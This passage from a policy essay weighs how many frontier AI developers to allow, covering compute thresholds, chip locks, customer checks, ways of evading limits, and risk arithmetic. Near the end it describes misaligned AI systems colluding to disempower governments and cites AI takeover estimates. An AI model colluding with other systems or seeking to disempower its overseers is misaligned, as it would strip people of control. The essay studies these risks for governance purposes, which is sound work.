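Reaching the frontier would be difficult. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, for a total of at least 500,000. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, already had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s in use at the end of 2025. The European chips will presumably be faster than H100s, but the leading developers are also buying more chips. The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI infrastructure, which is roughly the projected cost of one leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the project couldn't match American spending at first, and want it to bet on new methods instead.

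They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. However, that number includes people who left Canada or France long ago and have well-paid jobs in California. The project could try to recruit them, but they may not want to move.

A multinational project would be a better check on an American president than a sixth American lab, because he couldn't give it orders. But it would need chips from American companies, so he could use export controls to stop it from growing. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the project should publish its model weights, so the founders would have to decide. If they published them, any number of people could use the model, even though the project would add only one developer.

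Konwinski's research commons would add people who can examine frontier AI, but not another organization that can train it. Several governments already have or plan smaller public computing schemes, including NAIRR in the United States, AIRR in Britain and EuroHPC in Europe. A cluster costing a tenth as much as the leading one would require about $570 million in 2026 and $2.1 billion in 2028, which a large government could afford.

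With 10,000 H100s, the commons would reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The limit is meant to stop dangerous developers, but it would also stop some of the people who check on them.

| Proposal | Who could train at the frontier | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international body | Member states, under voting rules not yet written |
| Allied partnership | One Western project, and possibly Chinese developers | The US government, after consulting allies and companies |
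| Licensing | Every company that a regulator approves | The companies, subject to national regulators |
| Multinational project | Today's developers and one more | Member states and appointed managers |
| Research commons | Today's developers | Presumably the commons' scientists and funders |

### Requiring several parties to approve a run

Sastry and colleagues describe a way to stop labs from acting alone without giving everything to one owner. Engineers would design AI chips to start a large job only after several parties, such as the lab, a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had approved it with their own cryptographic keys. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that take more than one authorised person to open.

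Under this system there would be no holders. The five leading labs could keep their chips, staff and models, but none could start a large training run without the other parties' approval.

The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five parties judge training runs independently, and each mistakes 20% of dangerous runs for safe ones and refuses 10% of safe runs.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that a safe run goes ahead |
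|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

A majority rule stops most dangerous runs and hardly any safe ones. Requiring all five approvals would be better only if a dangerous run would do far more harm than blocking four in ten safe runs. But the parties might not judge independently. If they all relied on the lab's description of the run, they could make the same mistake.

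Each party with a veto over a training run would need to know enough about the run to judge it, and labs consider much of that information secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let a lab prove certain facts about a run without revealing the rest. They also warn that a veto gives each party a lot of power. A government could block a run because it disliked the company, and a rival lab could block one to protect its sales. Five parties in one country would also be as exposed to a president's pressure as five labs are.

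Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative. Nobody has shown that such locks would survive an attack by a determined state, and the millions of chips already in data centers don't have them. For the next few years, governments would have to rely on simpler methods.

### Compute thresholds and customer checks

Most proposals rely on a compute threshold. A regulator usually can't tell what a model can do until the developer has trained it, but it can estimate the training compute in advance. It can also find the machines, because a large cluster's power supply is hard to hide.

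Many developers rent their computers, so the cloud provider is a natural place to check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a rule modeled on the one that requires banks to verify who their customers are. Cloud providers would verify any customer whose use passed a compute threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. When it was written, American providers had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips.

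Providers already have most of the information they need because they bill by the hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Providers can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip.

A customer could avoid the check by splitting a training run across, say, ten providers, each of which would see only a tenth of the computing power used. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information with each other and the government, and they ask for guidance on how to do this without breaking antitrust law.

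Customer checks also miss companies that own their computers, such as Google and SpaceXAI. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies keep similar records of their own use. A company that wanted to hide a training run could falsify its records, so inspectors would need another source of evidence. Belfield mentions a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run might return its solution late.

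Even an honest compute provider has a reason to be lenient with a customer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues would have the government decide who gets access and the provider carry out the decision. They also discuss controls inside the chips. Manufacturers could slow a chip's connections to any chip outside an approved group, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster. They could also make chips stop working unless a regulator renewed their license, but a hacker who took over the licensing system might be able to switch off data centers worldwide.

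### What weakens a threshold

A compute threshold is an indirect way to limit capability. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The number of years until it takes only 10²⁴ is ln(100) / ln(g), where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. That is 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold it would take just over 13 months.

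At that point, 1,000 H100s could do in a month what 100,000 can do today. They would draw about 1.1 megawatts, no more than a large hospital, so a government could no longer find them by looking for huge power supplies. The calculation assumes that everyone learns the new methods. Labs keep many of these methods secret, so outsiders may take longer to reach that point unless someone leaks them.

A regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold to restrict the same capability. If the compute needed for that capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 3.3×10²⁵ after one year and 1.1×10²⁵ after two, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules. Belfield instead expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier models. Raising the threshold as the leading developers use more compute makes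 sense if the goal is to supervise them rather than to keep a particular capability from spreading.

Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. If governments ignored every cluster below 1,000 H100s, a hundred such clusters could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at full speed. The run would take longer in practice because the sites have to exchange results over slower connections. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. At that rate the run would take 49 to 67 days, which is still fast enough to be useful. The slowdown might be greater for a frontier model, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

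Smuggled chips add to the problem because they may not appear in any official record. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. Someone with 5% of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

People can avoid the threshold by downloading an open-weight model that someone else has trained. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the lag was three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall. For a criminal who only wants to use a dangerous capability, four months is a much more relevant delay than 2.6 or 4.2 years.

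The four-month lag depends on companies continuing to publish models close to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press the companies to stop when the models become dangerous enough, but a single developer that kept publishing would keep the lag short. A limit on who can train therefore needs a separate rule about who can publish, and China would have to accept that rule too.

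### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

Limiting who can train frontier models may achieve little in the long run if small developers eventually catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that they will, even if the largest developers keep increasing their spending much faster.

Their argument starts from a scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

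L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each doubling of compute reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by only about 10%, because the exponent is small.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a "meek" developer. Both start by spending $1,000 on a model, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The meek developer's spending per model stays the same, but better chips and algorithms make its money go about 3.9 times as far each year. The leader gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

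With those numbers, the gap in loss is 0.12 after one year and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it falls to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much. The gap shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the leader has almost no room left to improve.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from a similar trend but emphasises a different result. Greater efficiency lets more people afford a given capability (the access effect) and lets everyone build something better with the same money (the performance effect). The developer with the most compute therefore usually reaches new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

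The same formula as before gives the length of that delay. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current capability 2.1 years later if efficiency triples each year, or 1.3 years later if it increases sixfold each year. The developer could shorten the delay by increasing its own budget.

The two papers mostly agree that capabilities spread, but they differ on whether the leader's remaining advantage matters. Pilz and colleagues accept that this advantage can disappear when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, were already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s. But in a contest such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot of money.

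A small difference in accuracy can also grow over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%. If a task has 50 steps that all have to be right, the first model succeeds 61% of the time and the second 8%. Gundlach and colleagues also find in their own modeling that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with several steps.

Their theory covers models that learn to predict human text. They aren't sure it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from their own output, and much of the recent progress has come from those methods. Their evidence is also mixed. Cheap models have come close to the best ones in comparisons at a fixed price for running a model. But in a comparison that used model size as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

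The danger of misuse depends mainly on how long others take to build a model that can, for example, help someone make a pandemic virus, and on whether the leading lab uses that time to build defences. Whether the leader stays ahead hardly matters, because such a model is dangerous even if the leader has a better one. Pilz and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, think defence is more likely to work against hacking than against biological threats.

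The danger of a coup is different because it depends on one group being far ahead of everyone else. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that danger should shrink as the gap closes. They describe a "governance window" in which a few organisations have a large lead. Regulators then have only a few developers to watch, but those developers can also gather a lot of power. A limit on how many organisations may train frontier models would therefore be easiest to enforce when trusting those organisations is most dangerous.

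### Keeping a limit enforceable

Barnett asks what governments should do now if they might want to restrict AI development later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but many of his suggestions would also help a government that only wanted to license a few companies.

He would begin by having governments locate existing chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to prove their location before they work. Governments would also discourage chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. A few large data centers are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones. But the shift to renting would make the cloud companies more powerful, so a government that took this advice should also stop them from cutting off customers without a good reason.

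For distributed training, Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster. If that isn't enough, governments could lower the size at which monitoring begins, though this would mean inspecting many more innocent users. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training creates, but a skilled group might disguise it.

He has no comparable technical way to limit algorithmic progress. If governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months, he thinks they would probably have to restrict some research, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. Such restrictions would be a serious loss of freedom and could stop outside scientists from finding the labs' mistakes. They would also work badly once AI systems could do the research themselves.

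Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, a few chips can run them, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, although he admits that nobody can predict when that will happen.

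That uncertainty is a good reason to track chips now, because tracking is fairly cheap and a government can stop it later. It is a weaker reason to restrict research, because a government could use it to justify restrictions at any time, however safe the current models were.

How much enforcement a government needs depends on the arrangement it chooses. Licensing five American companies mostly means watching a few dozen large sites, and missing one small cluster wouldn't ruin the system. MAGIC would have to find nearly every group in the world that could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The allied partnership would fall in between, since it could control sales of new chips but not how China uses the chips it already has.

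A worldwide limit would need the United States and China to check on each other. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Satellite images, power supplies and sales records could reveal many large data centers without an inspection. Secret military sites would be harder to check, because each government would want proof that the other had no hidden chips there, but neither would want to let inspectors in.

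## Working out a number

Adding a developer makes a catastrophe more likely but makes it harder for one group to seize power. Finding the number of developers with the lowest total risk would require adding up both effects, but nobody knows how large they are. The calculation below therefore uses guesses, in round numbers, and is mainly useful for showing which guesses affect the answer most.

### Adding the two risks

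As before, the risk of a catastrophe over ten years is 1−(1−p)^(10N), where N is the number of holders and p is each holder's yearly chance of causing one. This example sets p at 0.1%. It also assumes that a sole holder would have a 20% chance of seizing power over the same ten years, and that each additional holder would halve the risk of anyone seizing power, as would happen if each rival had an independent 50% chance of exposing a plot in time. With N holders, that risk is 20% × 0.5^(N−1).

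| Holders | Catastrophe | Seized power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 1.98% | 10.00% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 2.96% | 5.00% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 3.92% | 2.50% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 4.88% | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 5.83% | 0.63% | 6.5% |

On these assumptions, the best number of holders is five. The fifth holder adds 0.96 percentage points of catastrophe risk and removes 1.25 points of the other risk. The sixth adds about as much catastrophe risk but removes only 0.63 points of the other risk.

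The sum is an upper bound on the chance that at least one of the two disasters happens, because it counts futures with both disasters twice. The double counting is small, at 0.06 percentage points with five holders if the two risks are independent.

The 20% isn't based on nonplus's estimate of 23%, which rests on different conditions and isn't about a world with a single developer.

Adding the risks also treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks a seizure of power is half as bad as a catastrophe should start from 10% instead of 20%, which lowers the best number to four. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad should start from 40%, which raises the best number to six. As a rule of thumb, the best number is log₂(S/10p), rounded up, where S is the starting risk of a seizure of power. Doubling S adds one holder, and dividing p by ten adds about three.

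### Changing the guesses

The next table gives the sum for other values of p. In the last column, racing makes p grow in proportion to the number of holders, so a sole holder has a yearly risk of 0.1% and each of five holders has a yearly risk of 0.5%.

| Holders | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.10% | 21.0% | 29.6% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 10.20% | 12.0% | **28.2%** | 13.9% |
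| 3 | 5.30% | 8.0% | 31.0% | **13.6%** |
| 4 | 2.90% | 6.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 1.75% | **6.1%** | 40.7% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 1.22% | 6.5% | 45.9% | 30.9% |
| 7 | 1.01% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 39.2% |
| 8 | **0.95%** | 7.8% | 55.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | 0.97% | 8.7% | 59.6% | 55.8% |

The best number is eight, five, two or three, depending on the column, but neighbouring numbers often give almost the same total risk. With p at 0.1%, four, five and six holders are within about a third of a percentage point of each other, so it isn't worth arguing over whether five is better than four. Getting p wrong matters much more. If a government settled on five holders and p turned out to be 1%, the total risk would be 40.7%, compared with 28.2% for two holders.

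Someone who can't choose between the three fixed values of p could give each a one-third chance and average the results. Three holders then give the lowest danger, at 14.8%, just below four at 15.0%. The best number is smaller than under the middle guess because most of the danger comes from the case where p is 1%.

Informed people disagree this much. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. If 50% were the ten-year risk from five holders, p would be about 1.4% and the best number would be one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Basu. That implies a p of at least 0.21% and a best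 number of at most four. Surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10%, which imply a best number of four or five. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites those medians as a low range. The best number rises to eight only if the ten-year risk from five holders is as low as about 0.5%.

These conversions are rough. Christiano's coin-flip estimate has no ten-year limit and applies to a world that takes few precautions, and none of these people was estimating the risk per developer. But the conversions show why two sensible people can agree about the danger of a coup and still disagree about whether the world should have one frontier developer or eight.

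### Where the sum goes wrong

The formula gives every holder the same p. Five careful holders with a p of 0.01% have a total risk of 1.75%, but if one of them is careless and has a p of 1%, the total is 11.2%.

Holders also differ in how dangerous they would be with a monopoly. If a single project had safeguards that cut its risk of seizing power from 20% to 5%, its total would be 6.0%, slightly lower than the total for five ordinary holders. Forethought similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project, or of several, matters much more than the difference between one and several. One of its proposals would limit a central project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies that compete to sell them. But Forethought hasn't seen a convincing account of what would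 stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power, so the 5% would be hard to achieve.

The halving is the most doubtful step. It assumes that each new holder only helps to stop the others, but the new holder's leader might also want to take over. Suppose instead that every holder's leader has a 20% chance of seizing power if nobody interferes, and that each rival still has an even chance of stopping the attempt. Adding a second holder then lowers the risk of seized power only from 20% to 19%, because either leader might try. Two holders would be no safer than one overall, and the best number would be seven or eight, with a total risk of about 8.9%.

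Rivals may also collude. Two companies that could expose each other might prefer to share the gains, and their AI systems might cooperate even if their executives don't. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, warns that if the American and Chinese armies both used badly misaligned AI trained in broadly similar ways, the systems might work together to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that playing AI systems against each other is hard to model, and that one system with a reason to seize power could destabilise the rest.

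An extra developer adds less risk of catastrophe if it shares a flaw with the others. If half of each developer's 0.1% risk came from one common flaw, a new developer would add only about half as much risk, and the best number would rise from five to six. But a developer that is similar to the others is also less useful as a check on them.

Five companies under one government could be the worst arrangement in the first table. If a president could make all five act together, they would have the catastrophe risk of five holders and the coup risk of one, for a total of 24.9%, compared with 21.0% for a sole holder. In nonplus's breakdown, about two-thirds of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from routes that involve more than a company leader. A milder version of the scenario assumes that the number of companies makes no difference to that two-thirds. The best number would then be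 three, with a total of 17.7%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a president would still have to win over more labs if there were more companies. But it shows that a sixth American company might add little to the protection that five already give.

A developer can also evade the limit in secret. If five approved holders each have a p of 0.1%, adding one secret developer with a p of 1% raises the total from 6.1% to 15.2%. Because the secret developer is hiding, it adds danger without restraining anyone else. Leicht expects that, unless someone intervenes, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models running on consumer hardware. The number of people who could cause a catastrophe would then keep rising, while the number of developers able to restrain the leader stayed the same. A calculation that uses a single N for both would become steadily less accurate.

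### Published models of the trade-off

No published model appears to weigh both dangers and produce a best number of developers. Forethought comes closest in subject, but they say they "haven't modeled it out". They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Spreading that risk over ten years and five holders gives a best number of four or more, which fits their preference for several projects. Forethought says this preference might be wrong if the danger of AI takeover or of spreading deadly technology were large enough to outweigh other considerations.

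Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the risk of catastrophe in the most detail. The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing labs divide their computers between capability research, safety research and customers. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

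| Labs | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The increase from 53% to 81% comes entirely from racing, because the main version of the model divides a fixed hazard among the labs. Another version gives each lab its own fixed hazard. Labs may then slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each additional lab, from one to five.

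These figures would change the answer completely. In Gan's formula, a lone lab has nobody to race, so it goes as slowly as labs under the common limit and its catastrophe risk is 6%. Adding the stipulated risk that a lab seizes power brings the total to about 26% for one lab, 63% for two and 80% for three. Two racing labs would be better than one only if a lone lab had more than a 94% chance of seizing power.

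That result depends heavily on the inputs, which Gan calls illustrative. The 75% for three labs is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that three labs spend half their computing on research. In a second version, the three-lab risk is 25% and the common limit lowers it to 3.8%. One lab still does better than three there, at about 24% to 30%, but by much less. It is also hard to believe that a real monopolist would spend only 0.06% of its computing on making better models, especially with Chinese rivals, which the model leaves out.

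Three labs that all obeyed a common speed limit would have a 6% risk of catastrophe and a 5% risk of seized power, or about 11% in total. With five labs the total would be about 7%. If a government can enforce such a limit, it can avoid most of the danger of racing and still keep the rivals that guard against a coup. But the limit has to bind every lab. When only one of the three slows to the common pace, the other two cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk falls only to 57%.

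Gan also finds that labs would slow to the same pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because none of them could get ahead. Publishing could also make a coup harder, since a plotter would have no lead to exploit. But it would give those methods to foreign rivals and anyone else with enough chips, and neither Gan's model nor the simple sum includes what they might do.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms in their model of speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence if there are fewer of them than this, but they race even when there are more and they expect to lose. The critical number is based only on what the firms stand to gain, and the best number for everyone else could be lower or higher. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number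 of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also think a public project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious, in which case adding a developer would reduce the danger.

They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, and expect its competitors to slow down if it can convincingly commit to slowing down itself. In Gan's model, competitors respond according to how much of the labs' value depends on winning the prize, and they may even speed up.

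Other models hold the number of players at two. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their AI models are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race if the models are far ahead. The danger from each developer can therefore jump even when the number of developers stays the same, which a fixed p can't capture.

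*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries instead. Both tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the risk they see in hurrying, and cooperation is more stable when the risk is greater. Cutting the number of American labs from five to one would leave the same two countries in this race.

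None of these models includes the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that people who weigh this loss against concentrated power usually try to prevent the danger they understand best, without noticing that they have ruled out the solutions to the other. Including the loss of influence would add a third term to the calculation, which would probably rise with the number of developers, but nobody has offered even a rough estimate of it.
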